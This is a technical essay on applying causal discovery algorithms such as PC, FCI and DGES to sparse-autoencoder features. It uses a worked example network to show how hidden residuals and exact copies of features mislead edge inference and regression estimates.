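Hidden variables can make PC's search miss a separating set. Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, give a five-variable example in which separating X from Y requires the set {U, V, Z}, even though Z is not adjacent to X or Y. One such graph has the edges X ↔ U, U → Y, Y ↔ V, V → X, Z → U and Z → V. The set must include U to block X ↔ U → Y, and V to block X ← V ↔ Y. But U and V are both colliders on the path X ↔ U ← Z → V ↔ Y, so conditioning on them opens that path, and only adding Z blocks it again. By the time PC tests sets of three variables, it has deleted Z's edges to X and Y, so it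 never tries Z and leaves a false edge between X and Y.

FCI therefore adds a second search. If any set separates X from Y, a set called D-SEP does too. D-SEP contains the variables reachable from X along a path whose intermediate nodes are all colliders and whose nodes are all ancestors of X or Y. Which variables are ancestors is not yet known at this stage, so FCI uses a larger set, Possible-D-SEP, that is certain to include D-SEP. It contains every variable reachable from X along a path on which each intermediate node is or could still be a collider. For each remaining edge, FCI tests subsets of Possible-D-SEP and deletes the edge if one of them separates the pair.

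This search takes the most computation. According to Claassen and colleagues, for N variables with at most k neighbors each, PC needs about N^(k+2) independence tests in the worst case, whereas FCI may have to try all of the roughly 2^N subsets. Their modified version of FCI needs at most about N^(2(k+2)) tests. For a dictionary with 16,000 features and k = 3, even N^(k+2) is about 10^21, so in practice a researcher would have to select a small number of features first. Claassen and colleagues also observe that the extra search usually removes very few edges.

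After the second search, FCI discards its orientations and identifies the colliders again, using the final set of edges. It then applies orientation rules until none of them changes the graph. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) states the first four.

Rule 1 applies when the edge between X and Z has an arrowhead at Z, the edge between Z and Y has a circle at Z, and X and Y are not adjacent. If Z were a collider, FCI would already have found it, so the second edge must be Z → Y. Rule 2 prevents cycles. For instance, if X → Z → Y and the edge between X and Y has a circle at Y, the circle becomes an arrowhead, because Y cannot affect X. Rule 3 adds an arrowhead in a particular arrangement of four variables. Rule 4 uses longer paths to decide whether a node is a collider when its two neighbors are adjacent, which the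 simple test for colliders can't do.

### Completeness and assumptions

The original orientation rules were sound, so every mark they produced was correct if the independences were correct. But they could leave a circle where the independences determined the mark. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) explains that they found all the arrowheads but not all the tails. Zhang (2008), in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, added six rules and proved that the extended algorithm is complete, so every remaining circle represents a real ambiguity. Rules 5 to 7 matter only under selection bias, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) omits them because it excludes selection.

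This guarantee covers only what conditional independences can reveal, and hidden-variable graphs can constrain data in other ways. Richardson and colleagues discuss a graph with the arrows X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 and X1 → X3, together with a hidden common cause of X2 and X4. The four measured variables have no conditional independences at all, so FCI returns an edge between every pair and a circle at every end. Nevertheless, the graph implies that the sum over x2 of

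p(x4 | x1, x2, x3) · p(x2 | x1)

does not depend on x1. Under the causal interpretation, this means that X1 has no effect on X4 once an intervention has fixed X3. FCI cannot discover this, because the constraint is not an independence in the observed data.

FCI assumes that the measured and hidden variables together form an acyclic graph that satisfies the causal Markov condition, and that the distribution is faithful to that graph. It also assumes that the cases come from one population and that the independence tests give correct answers, which usually requires a large sample. If selection is possible, the algorithm must allow for undirected edges. FCI doesn't assume causal sufficiency, a particular number of hidden variables, or a particular form for the equations. Faithfulness is the doubtful assumption for a network without noise.

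### PC and FCI on the example network

At c = 0, the example network is faithful, and we can compare the two algorithms by hand. The features are a = u, y1 = u + v and y2 = v. The table shows the correlation between each pair of features, first on its own and then with the third held fixed.

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given the third feature |
|---|---|---|
| a and y1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| y1 and y2 | 0.71 | 1 |
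| a and y2 | 0 | −1 |

The only independence is between a and y2, which depend on separate inputs. PC deletes the edge between them and records the empty set as their separating set. It keeps the other two edges because every test finds their endpoints dependent. Since y1 is not in the separating set, PC marks y1 as a collider and returns a → y1 ← y2.

The arrow from y2 to y1 is false, because both are outputs of the same layer and neither affects the other. A patch exposes the error, but more observations would not, since y1 = a + y2 holds exactly on every input. On the input u = v = 1, y1 is 2 and y2 is 1. If we set y2 to 3, PC's graph with this equation predicts that y1 will rise to 4, but y1 stays at 2.

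FCI deletes the same edge and finds the same collider. Its second search repeats tests that have already failed, and none of the orientation rules applies, so it returns a o→ y1 ←o y2. This PAG represents four MAGs:

- a → y1 ← y2
- a ↔ y1 ← y2
- a → y1 ↔ y2
- a ↔ y1 ↔ y2

PC's answer is one of the four, so FCI has not shown that it is wrong. FCI has only avoided choosing it without evidence.

The network's architecture provides the missing evidence. Since y1 and y2 are in the same layer, y2 cannot affect y1, so the circle at y2 must be an arrowhead. This gives y1 ↔ y2, which is correct. PC would still fail with the same knowledge, because no DAG over these three features that respects the order of the layers can explain why y1 and y2 are perfectly correlated given a. Therefore, y1 and y2 must share a hidden cause.

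Layer order does not resolve the circle at a. It rules out an effect of y1 on a, which the arrowhead at y1 had already ruled out, but it does not show whether a affects y1. Patching shows that it does, because y1 changes when a is patched. The two-headed edge also does not identify the hidden cause, since either the residual r or the input v behind it would produce the same edge.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

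Independence tests on real samples sometimes give wrong results, and FCI runs so many tests that some errors are almost inevitable. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) presents FCIT, an algorithm designed to run fewer tests. FCIT first finds a DAG-like graph that scores well on a measure of fit, then runs only tests that condition on sets that would block the specific paths between two variables. It also rejects any change that would produce an invalid PAG.

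A simulation study compared FCIT with FCI and other variants on linear data with 100 measured variables, 10 hidden ones and 1,000 cases, averaging over 20 runs. An arrowhead at Y on the edge between X and Y counted as correct if Y had no effect on X in the true graph. Of the edges with arrowheads, 65 percent were correct for FCI and 99 percent for FCIT. FCI returned a valid PAG in 5 percent of runs, and FCIT did so in every run. FCI was faster, taking about 1 second per run compared with 24 for FCIT.

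Two-headed edges were far less reliable. Ramsey and colleagues counted one as correct if a hidden variable was a direct cause of both endpoints. For every method that could produce such edges, fewer than 10 percent were correct, and for FCIT none were. A deliberately crude method that never draws two-headed edges matched FCIT on arrowheads. In a large graph, then, a two-headed edge from any of these algorithms is weak evidence of a hidden common cause. Interpretability researchers have some advantages, since they can run a network on as many inputs as they like and can often use layer order to exclude false arrows. But a larger sample doesn't help if the distribution violates faithfulness exactly.

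Another approach is to train a model to infer the causal graph. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) train a transformer with about 139 million parameters on synthetic datasets whose causal graphs are known. Given a new dataset, it outputs a probability for each possible arrow and a separate probability that each pair of variables has a hidden common cause. On 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.531, compared with 0.516 for the best of 18 other methods. It averaged 0.875 edge errors per variable, compared with 0.956. These gains are modest, and both F1 scores are low.

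Carey and colleagues define a new kind of graph for systems with both hidden variables and selection. Two DAGs have the same graph of this kind if and only if no combination of observation and arbitrary interventions on the measured variables can distinguish them. MAGs are coarser, so experiments can sometimes distinguish DAGs that have the same MAG. Ordinary latent projection also loses information. It gives the same three two-headed edges whether three variables share one hidden cause or each pair has a separate one, although only the first case allows every joint distribution. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, look for further information in rank constraints, a generalization of conditional independence that researchers had not previously adapted to selection bias.

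Experiments on the measured variables cannot distinguish some causal graphs. Carey and colleagues describe a step that removes the arrows into a hidden variable and draws arrows from each of its causes to each of its effects. No such experiment can tell the new graph from the old one. In the gas grill, someone who can observe and set only the knob, flame and gauge cannot tell whether the knob acts through a hidden gas level or affects the flame and gauge directly, with an unrelated hidden variable also affecting both. Telling these apart requires access to the hidden variable itself. An interpretability researcher has that access, though a grill owner may not.

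Most of these methods were designed for noisy data. Blöbaum and colleagues assume that each variable has its own independent noise term, but features in a forward pass have no such term. Before applying FCIT to data on forest fires in Algeria, Ramsey and colleagues removed the fire-weather indices that were deterministic functions of other variables.

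## Does FCI still work when every variable is computed without noise?

FCI allows for hidden common causes, but it relies on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* notes that real datasets often violate this assumption. In a network without noise, some violations are exact. FCI may then delete the edge between a cause and its effect, and allowing for hidden variables does not restore it.

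### Extra independences

Consider the chain X → Y → Z, where Y is an exact function of X and Z also depends on some noise. The graph implies that X and Z are independent given Y. In the data, Y and Z are also independent given X, because Y is constant once X is known. The graph does not imply this second independence, because no set of variables d-separates two nodes joined by an arrow.

PC and FCI correctly delete the edge between X and Z, but because of the extra independence they also delete the edge between Y and Z. Z ends up with no edges, although it depends on both other variables.

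*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Clark Glymour in listing two ways that exact functions create extra independences. The conditioning set can determine one of the two variables being compared, as it does in the chain, or it can determine some other set that separates them. For example, suppose a feature g drives two later features and is itself a function of an earlier feature f. Conditioning on f fixes g and so makes the later features independent, even though f is not on the path between them.

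Li and colleagues say that deterministic relations always violate faithfulness, which is slightly too strong. In the example network with c = 0, y1 = a + y2 holds exactly, yet the distribution of a, y1 and y2 is faithful. Each of these features is determined only by the other two together, so there is no fourth variable for it to be independent of given the other two.

### A copied feature

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a feature can reach the next layer almost unchanged. We can represent this by adding a feature y3 = 2a to layer 2 of the example network, keeping c = 0. The measured features are now a = u, y1 = u + v, y2 = v and y3 = 2u. The correct ancestral graph has the edges a → y1, a → y3 and y1 ↔ y2.

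The correlation between a and y1 is 0.71, and patching a moves y1 one for one. But given y3, a is constant and therefore independent of y1. Given a, y3 is constant and also independent of y1. FCI deletes both edges, although only the second deletion is correct. It keeps the edge between a and y3 and the one between y1 and y2, and returns two unconnected pieces:

- a o–o y3
- y1 o–o y2

Without y3, FCI returned a o→ y1 ←o y2, which was correct but incomplete. Measuring y3 as well removed the edge between a and y1, and therefore the collider that had oriented the edge between y1 and y2.

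Hidden variables cannot explain this pattern. In any DAG, if y3 d-separates a from y1, and a d-separates y3 from y1, then y1 is d-separated from both a and y3 with nothing held fixed. This is the intersection property of d-separation, and it holds even if some nodes are hidden. In the data, the first two independences hold but the third does not, so no DAG is faithful to the data. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument for a list of numbers, their mean, and a third variable that depends on the mean.

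Some weaker versions of faithfulness also fail here. For example, a and y1 violate adjacency-faithfulness, which requires only that variables joined by an edge remain dependent given any set of other variables. According to *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019), earlier work on such weaker assumptions had considered only causally sufficient sets of variables.

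A researcher can at least detect the failure, because FCI's two unconnected pieces imply that a and y1 are independent, but their correlation is 0.71.

Copies in real networks are often inexact, partly because researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. Suppose y3 also contains a small contribution from a third independent input, with a standard deviation 1 percent of y3's. The correlation between a and y1 given y3 is then 0.01 instead of 0. A standard test at the 5 percent level needs a sample of about 80,000 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the contribution's standard deviation is 10 percent of y3's, a sample of about 800 is enough. A larger sample can therefore solve the problem for near copies but not for exact ones.

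### D-separation

A modified version of d-separation predicts many of the extra independences. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published it in 1990 as D-separation, with a capital D. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that it is equivalent to a two-step procedure:

1. Add to the conditioning set every endogenous variable whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
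2. Test for ordinary d-separation given the enlarged set, treating any variable in that set as separated from everything.

*Bayes-Ball* (2013) describes the added variables as "effectively observed". For example, if two coins determine whether someone wins a prize, anyone who has seen both coins can work out the result.

In the chain, conditioning on X also adds Y to the conditioning set, because X is Y's only parent. Y is therefore D-separated from Z, which matches the data. Adding a variable cannot open a path on which it is a collider, because the procedure adds a variable only when its parents are already in the set, and those parents block the path.

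Geiger and Pearl had described a similar criterion, ID-separation, in *On the Logic of Causal Models* in 1988. It is complete in the sense that it finds every independence that follows from the graph and from knowing which variables are functions of their parents. Verma and Pearl state the same result in *Causal Networks*, also from 1988. However, the criterion does not take into account what those functions are, and a particular function can create more independences.

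In the copied-feature example, conditioning on a adds y3, which is correct. Conditioning on y3 adds nothing, because the network does not compute a from y3, even though y3 = 2a determines a. D-separation therefore misses the independence of a and y1 given y3, which led FCI to delete a true edge. It also misses that y1 and y2 together determine a by subtraction. If y3 were a² instead, it would not determine the sign of a, so a and y1 would remain dependent given y3, and FCI would keep the edge.

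Garrabrant and colleagues cite their example of the mean as a case that D-separation misses. Mooij's formulation of D-separation does cover this case, because conditioning on the list of numbers adds the mean to the conditioning set. However, the copied feature supports their broader claim that D-separation is incomplete.

FCI may therefore wrongly remove an edge whenever other measured features determine the value of either endpoint. Near copies are the main danger because FCI tests small conditioning sets first, but larger sets can have the same effect. If features are linear functions of a d-dimensional activation, then d linearly independent features determine the activation and therefore every other feature of that layer.

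### Methods that allow for exact functions

The simplest remedy is to remove y3 or merge it with a. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that exact relations inside a vector can coexist with faithfulness between vectors. If a and y3 form a single node, FCI again finds that this node and y2 both have edges into y1. This result does not show whether a or y3 affects y1, but layer order rules out y3 because it is in the same layer as y1. Merging requires knowing which features are redundant, which is easy for copies and harder for relations among many features.

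In 2007, Glymour proposed a procedure that restricts which variables an algorithm may condition on. The causal discovery package Tetrad includes a version called PCD. According to the Tetrad manual, PCD looks for exact or nearly exact relations and avoids the independence tests that these relations would make misleading. In the y3 network, skipping every test in which the conditioning set determines one of the two tested variables preserves the edge between a and y1, but also a false edge between y3 and y1.

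PCD assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so layer order is enough to rule out the false edge. Layer order would work less well in FCI, which allows hidden common causes. Since neither y3 nor y1 can affect the other, FCI would have to orient the edge as y3 ↔ y1, wrongly indicating a hidden common cause.

Li and colleagues use a score-based method, which looks for the graph with the best balance between fit and number of edges instead of deleting edges one test at a time. An exhaustive search of this kind succeeds if the true graph and its equivalents are the only sparsest graphs that satisfy the Markov condition. The variables a, y1 and y3 don't meet this requirement, because y3 ← a → y1 and a ← y3 → y1 both satisfy the Markov condition with two edges. No graph with only one edge satisfies it, so the search at least keeps y1 connected. Layer order then rules out the second graph.

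Exhaustive search is slow, so their algorithm, DGES, uses it sparingly. DGES first finds the smallest sets of variables linked by an exact relation, then runs a faster greedy search that ignores any independence arising because the conditioning set fixes one of the variables. This leaves some unnecessary edges, which DGES removes with an exhaustive search restricted to the linked variables and their neighbors. DGES also adds a small constant to the noise variance, because the usual score contains the logarithm of that variance, which has no finite value when the variance is zero.

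The guarantee for DGES covers only edges with at least one endpoint outside every exact relation. That endpoint must also have fewer than n − 1 causes in each linked set of n variables. A set of three, such as height, weight and body mass index, may contain at most one of its causes, and a pair, such as a and y3, may contain none. In the full example network, y3 = 2a and y1 = a + y2 link all four features, so the guarantee covers no edges.

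Li and colleagues also analyzed US census data on 3,000 people, with variables for age, sex, occupation, income and adjusted income, which was income times a constant. PC connected the two income variables to each other and to nothing else, the same error that FCI makes with a and y3. DGES kept them connected to the other variables, linking income to occupation and adjusted income to age and sex. But the two income variables carry the same information, so nothing in the data supports dividing the links this way.

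None of these methods allows for hidden common causes. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) does, and describes its results as the first on identifying causal structure with both hidden common causes and exact relations. In its model, each variable is a linear combination of other variables and independent sources, and several variables can share a source. A separate method must first recover how much each source contributes to each variable. Independent component analysis can do this if the sources are not Gaussian.

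Yang and colleagues' model requires every effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. This excludes y3 = 2a, and they note that observations are not enough to determine the direction of an exact relation between two variables. Even without y3, the example network fails one of their conditions for a unique answer. The input v enters both y1 and y2, so y1 = a + v and y1 = a + y2 fit the data equally well. Their algorithm would select the second equation, which gives the same false arrow from y2 to y1 that PC produced.

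Garrabrant and colleagues' factored space models replace the graph with a set of independent factors, and every variable is a function of those factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors it depends on, given whatever is known. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common, which is true exactly when the variables are statistically independent for every choice of distributions for the factors.

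If u and v take finitely many values, they can serve as the factors of the example network. The history of a is {u}, the history of y2 is {v}, and the history of y1 is {u, v}. Given y3, a is constant and its history is empty, so the model correctly implies that a is independent of y1. The paper provides a representation and a theorem but no way to learn the factors from data.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | Hidden common causes? |
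|---|---|---|---|
| Glymour's procedure and PCD | The algorithm can detect the exact relations | No proof that it finds the right graph | No |
| DGES | A unique sparsest graph; no violations of faithfulness except those due to exact relations | Edges with an endpoint outside every exact relation, up to equivalence | No |
| Linear models with shared sources | Linearity; recoverable sources; every effect has a source its cause lacks | All effects, if and only if two further conditions hold | Yes |
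| Factored space models | Finitely many values; independent factors | An exact criterion for independence | Yes, as unobserved factors or functions of them |

### What observation adds to patching

For a trained network, layer order and patching supply much of what these algorithms try to infer. When the graph is known, exact functions can even be useful. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that knowing which variables are functions of their parents, even without knowing the functions, can make it possible to calculate an effect from observations that otherwise couldn't be calculated from them. But many standard results assume positivity, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The example network violates this, since no input gives both a = 1 and y3 = 5.

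Observation still takes less compute than patching. One run per input records every feature in the dictionary, whereas patching 16,000 features one at a time takes 16,000 runs. Correlations can therefore help a researcher choose which features to patch. But as the y3 network shows, a missing edge in FCI's output is a poor reason not to patch a feature. Observations also show which combinations of feature values occur on real inputs, and therefore which patches would create an unnatural state.

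### Adding random perturbations

A researcher can also give the network the independent variation that FCI needs. On each run, the researcher adds a separate random number to each measured feature, records these numbers, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Unlike a patch that sets a feature to a fixed value, this leaves the feature responsive to its own causes. The equations of the example network become:

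- a = u + e_a
- y1 = a + r + e_1
- y2 = r + e_2
- y3 = 2a + e_3

The copy, y3, needs its own perturbation, because it would reproduce any perturbation made only to a. If each perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and c = 0, the correlation between a and y1 given y3 rises from 0 to 0.21, while y3 and y1 remain independent given a. FCI then keeps the true edge, deletes the false one and returns y3 o–o a o→ y1 ←o y2. As before, layer order turns the last edge into y1 ↔ y2.

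The recorded perturbations amount to a randomized experiment on every feature at once, because each one is independent of everything except what it affects. We can therefore use them to measure total effects without FCI. With c = 0.5, regressing y1 on a gives a slope of 1.4, but regressing y1 on e_a gives 1, the true effect.

FCI can still use the perturbations to check for confounding. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) pool data from different experimental conditions and add variables that describe the conditions. They then run an ordinary discovery algorithm, using what they know about how these variables relate to the system. Here e_a can be such a variable, since nothing in the network affects it. When c = 0, e_a and y1 are independent given a, which shows that no hidden variable confounds the effect of a on y1. When c = 0.5, their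 correlation given a is −0.20, because conditioning on a opens a path through u and the residual. The perturbation therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same arrow from a to y1 in the ancestral graph of the features alone.

The added variables can bring back exact relations. If a researcher patches a to 2 in every run of one dataset, the dataset's label fixes a for those runs. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) face a related problem in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, because a dataset's label determines the variables that describe its context. Their algorithm first tests the links between the context variables and the system, then tests whether the label has further influence.

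Large perturbations can push activations to values that no input produces, so the results may not hold for the original network. Smaller perturbations keep activations closer to their normal values but require more data. An 80 percent chance of detecting the dependence between a and y1 given y3 requires about 170 inputs when the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 13,000 when it is 0.05.

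## Is the residual a hidden common cause?

In the example network with c = 0.5, every pair of features has a hidden common cause, but not always the same one. The residual r affects y1 and y2 but not a, so it is a common cause of y1 and y2, but not of a and y1 or of a and y2.

*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) defines a hidden common cause of two measured variables in a DAG as an unmeasured variable with a directed path to each of them, where every variable along the way is also unmeasured. The residual r fits this definition for y1 and y2. For a and y2, only the input u fits. It affects a directly and y2 through r, which is unmeasured. If a researcher recorded r, u would no longer be a hidden common cause of a and y2, but it would still be a hidden common cause of a and r.

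In a language model, earlier activations take the place of u. They help determine both the features and the residual at a given layer, and the residual carries part of their influence forward.

The residual can also confound the effect of one later feature on another, because it can persist through several layers, as a copied feature can. Suppose a third layer of the example network has a feature z = y1 + r. Patching y1 to increase it by 1 also increases z by 1, but regressing z on y1 gives a slope of 1.54 because r affects both y1 and z.

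| Pair | Hidden common cause | Slope of the second on the first | Effect of patching the first by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and y1 | u, which reaches y1 through r | 1.5 | 1 |
| a and y2 | u, which reaches y2 through r | 0.5 | 0 |
| y1 and y2 | r | 0.54 | 0 |
| y1 and z | r | 1.54 | 1 |

Even with a held fixed, y1 and y2 correlate perfectly because v still changes both. But a real residual is a vector with thousands of coordinates, and two later features may respond to different directions in it. Suppose one feature depends on w1·r and another on w2·r, where w1 and w2 are vectors of weights. Among inputs with the same layer-1 features, the residual gives these two features a covariance of w1ᵀΣw2, where Σ is the covariance matrix of r among those inputs. This is zero if the two features respond to uncorrelated parts of r. So even if a graph has arrows from one error node to two features, the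 residual may not make them vary together.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a later feature is y = βa + γr, where β is the effect of patching a by 1 and γ is the effect of patching r by 1. The slope from regressing y on a is

cov(y, a) / var(a) = β + γ · cov(r, a) / var(a).

The omitted-variable bias is therefore γ, the effect of r on the outcome, times the slope of r on a. For both y1 and y2, γ is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so the bias is 0.5.

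The later layer's weights determine γ, but the slope of r on a also depends on the inputs. If u and v had a correlation of 0.6, the slope of r on a would be 1.1 and the slope of y1 on a would be 2.1. Patching a would still move y1 by 1.

A small residual can cause a large bias if later layers are sensitive to it. Published figures can also understate residuals. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model in which one direction holds about 99.9 percent of the activation variance. The dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

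Later features in real networks are usually not linear functions of r. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive an exact formula for this more general case. It gives the gap between the change in output that a linear regression on a feature predicts and the average first-order effect of an intervention, which they calculate from gradients. The gap has three parts:

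- The slope that the regression fits across prompts may differ from the model's average local slope, because the output is a curved function of the activation.
- The regression may attribute to the feature the effects of other quantities that vary with it. This is the omitted-variable term.
- The size of the intervention may vary across prompts along with the model's sensitivity to it. This can happen when a researcher sets a feature to zero, because the size of the change depends on the feature's value.

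The example network is linear, and a patch that raises a by 1 is the same size on every input, so only the omitted-variable term remains. Guo and colleagues illustrate this term with an activation that contains the same number X twice. The output depends only on the second copy, but the regression uses the first. The regression predicts an effect of 1, but changing the first copy has no effect, so the bias is 1. If we call the first copy the feature and the second the residual, the bias formula also gives 1 × 1 = 1.

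They also measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They used a statistical measure of importance to select features. The median effect of intervening on a feature was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of its regression coefficient, depending on the model. The omitted-variable term was typically 41 to 59 percent of the coefficient's size. These figures show how misleading regression on a feature can be, but not how much the residual contributes, because the omitted quantities also include other features and activations at other token positions.

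### Splitting the residual

A forward pass adds no noise, so the residual r has no variation of its own. If u is measured, it determines the 0.5u part of the residual, and the rest is v. Once u is held fixed, only v can make later features vary together.

Evans proves a general version of this result for the step that Carey and colleagues describe, which removes the arrows into a hidden variable and adds arrows from that variable's parents to its effects. The new graph allows exactly the same distributions over the measured variables as the original. In the proof, the original hidden variable is a function of its parents and an independent error term, and the new hidden variable is the error term alone.

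In the example network, u is the parent of r and v acts as its error term. The step adds the arrows u → y1 and u → y2, and leaves v as a hidden common cause of y1 and y2. The equations become:

- y1 = a + 0.5u + v
- y2 = 0.5u + v

The result still holds for exact functions, because Evans's definition of a model explicitly permits them. Carey and colleagues go further and treat every measured variable as an exact function of its parents, so any randomness must come from a hidden parent. This describes a network well, because the only unexplained variation comes from parts of the input that the graph omits.

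Evans also shows when a hidden variable without parents can be dropped. If it affects only one measured variable, it acts as ordinary noise. With u and a measured and y2 left out, v would be noise in y1 and would confound nothing. A hidden variable can also be dropped if another hidden variable without parents affects everything it affects. Here u affects a, y1 and y2, while v affects only y1 and y2. If u is unmeasured, a single hidden common cause of all three features is enough, and we cannot tell from the features alone that it combines two separate inputs.

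The new arrows must start at the residual's actual parents, so the arrow to y2 starts at u. An arrow a → y2 would be false even though a equals u on every input, because patching a does not change r. In a language model, the corresponding arrows start from any tokens or earlier-layer features that help compute the residual.

#### If v is constant

Suppose v is 0 on every input. Then r = 0.5a, y1 = 1.5a and y2 = 0.5a. Once a is fixed, y1 and y2 no longer vary, so there is no remaining correlation for a hidden common cause to explain. A graph with the arrows a → y1 and a → y2 satisfies the Markov condition, but the arrow a → y2 is false, and the regression slopes are still 1.5 and 0.5. The bias in these slopes therefore comes from 0.5u, the part of the residual that varies with a, while v causes only the correlation between y1 and y2 that remains once a is fixed.

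Variation in v confounds y1 and y2, but a researcher can remove the bias by recording the residual r. Regressing y1 on both a and r then gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 1. If v is constant, r is an exact multiple of a, so the regression cannot separate their effects.

Guo and colleagues prove a related limit on observational evidence. If an intervention moves the average activation in a direction in which activations do not naturally vary, observations of activations and outputs are compatible with any effect, positive or negative. Patching a is such an intervention when v is constant, because the activations of layer 1 then all lie on the line (u, 0.5u) and the patch moves them off it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, and almost all of a typical intervention lay outside the directions in which those prompts' activations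 varied.

#### If the whole input is included

When both u and v are measured, they determine the residual completely, and no hidden common cause remains. Chen and Darwiche describe a procedure for removing variables that are exact functions of their parents, and prove that it doesn't change whether an effect can be calculated from observations. Removing r this way gives the same two equations as before, but with v measured.

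Including the whole input therefore eliminates hidden confounding, but a researcher still cannot calculate the effect of a from observations, because holding u fixed also fixes a. Regressing y1 on a, u and v determines only the sum of the coefficients on a and u, which is 1.5. Chen and Darwiche discuss a similar case, in which adjusting for a measured common cause works only with a positivity assumption. The network here violates that assumption.

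### How predictable are real residuals?

In a real model, we do not know in advance how much of the residual varies with the features. The most detailed evidence comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict each residual from the activation it came from using linear regression. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from a large text collection and tested them on the rest.

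The regressions typically predicted about half of the variance of the residual vector (15 to 72 percent across dictionaries) and 70 to 95 percent of the variance of its squared length. Residual vectors were less predictable for dictionaries with more directions or with more features active at once. Reconstructions that are too short cannot fully explain this predictability, because they would leave residuals parallel to the activations, and the predicted residuals had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations.

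Engels and colleagues propose that a residual has three components:

- Absent features are ones that the network uses but the dictionary has not learned.
- A dense component is one that no small set of directions can represent.
- Introduced error arises because the dictionary's directions and coefficients differ from those of the features it is trying to represent.

They suspect that the linearly predictable part of the residual is mostly absent features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. In a test on artificial data, they added noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively.

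They also trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of a real residual. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to be learned. The nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes them worse, and adding back either part of the residual improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

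If this account is right, absent features are the most likely hidden common causes, because they can vary separately from the measured features, as v does. Introduced error is more likely to resemble 0.5u, because it depends on features the dictionary has learned.

#### Predictability and confounding

High predictability from the activation does not show that the residual confounds the effects of features. The activation includes the residual, so part of the predictability is automatic. In the example network, the second coordinate of layer 1 is r itself, so a regression on layer 1 would predict r perfectly for every value of c, even c = 0, where r is independent of a and causes no bias. The bias depends on how well the *features* predict r. Feature a predicts 20 percent of the variance of r when c = 0.5 and none when c = 0.

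There is a mathematical reason to expect little correlation between a residual and the features of its own dictionary. If we hold the coefficients fixed and choose the directions and the constant vector to minimize the squared error, the residual is uncorrelated with every coefficient. In the example network, this would change a's direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and reduce the residual to v. Patching a would then move both coordinates of layer 1 instead of only the first.

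Real dictionaries may satisfy this condition only approximately, partly because training often penalizes large coefficients. The condition also applies only on average over the training data. Researchers usually build feature graphs from a narrow set of prompts, where features and residuals may be correlated even if they are uncorrelated in general. Even without correlation, features and residuals can depend on each other nonlinearly, and y1 and y2 can still share v.

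Engels and colleagues ran one test closer to what the bias formula requires. For one dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they predicted the residual from the reconstructions of the model components that feed into that layer. The reconstructions explained between 6 and 10 percent of the residual's variance. In the example network, 10 percent corresponds to c = 1/3, which still gives a slope of 0.33 for y2 on a, where the true effect is 0. The bias in a real model could be larger or smaller, since it also depends on how strongly the residual affects the outcome.

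They also found that the dictionary's reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear part of the residual. They warn that this may be misleading, because they obtain the nonlinear part by subtracting a linear function of the activation, and the activation contains the reconstruction.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the main tests with dictionaries trained only on medical text. These explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose dictionaries for the same models. Their residuals were smaller and less linearly predictable, with a larger nonlinear share. This supports the idea that the predictable part of the residual contains many features missing from the dictionary, since a specialized dictionary has more room to learn its subject's features. A researcher who studies one subject may therefore be able to eliminate some hidden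 common causes by training a dictionary on that subject.

### Which conclusions fail

**Edges inferred from features that are active together.** When c = 0.5, no two of a, y1 and y2 are independent, whether or not the third is held fixed. The PC algorithm therefore keeps all three edges, although only the one between a and y1 is correct. The edge between a and y2 appears because u affects both, and the edge between y1 and y2 appears because r affects both.

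At c = 0, PC draws a false arrow within a layer, from y2 to y1. Layer order rules this arrow out, but the two features are still related through the residual.

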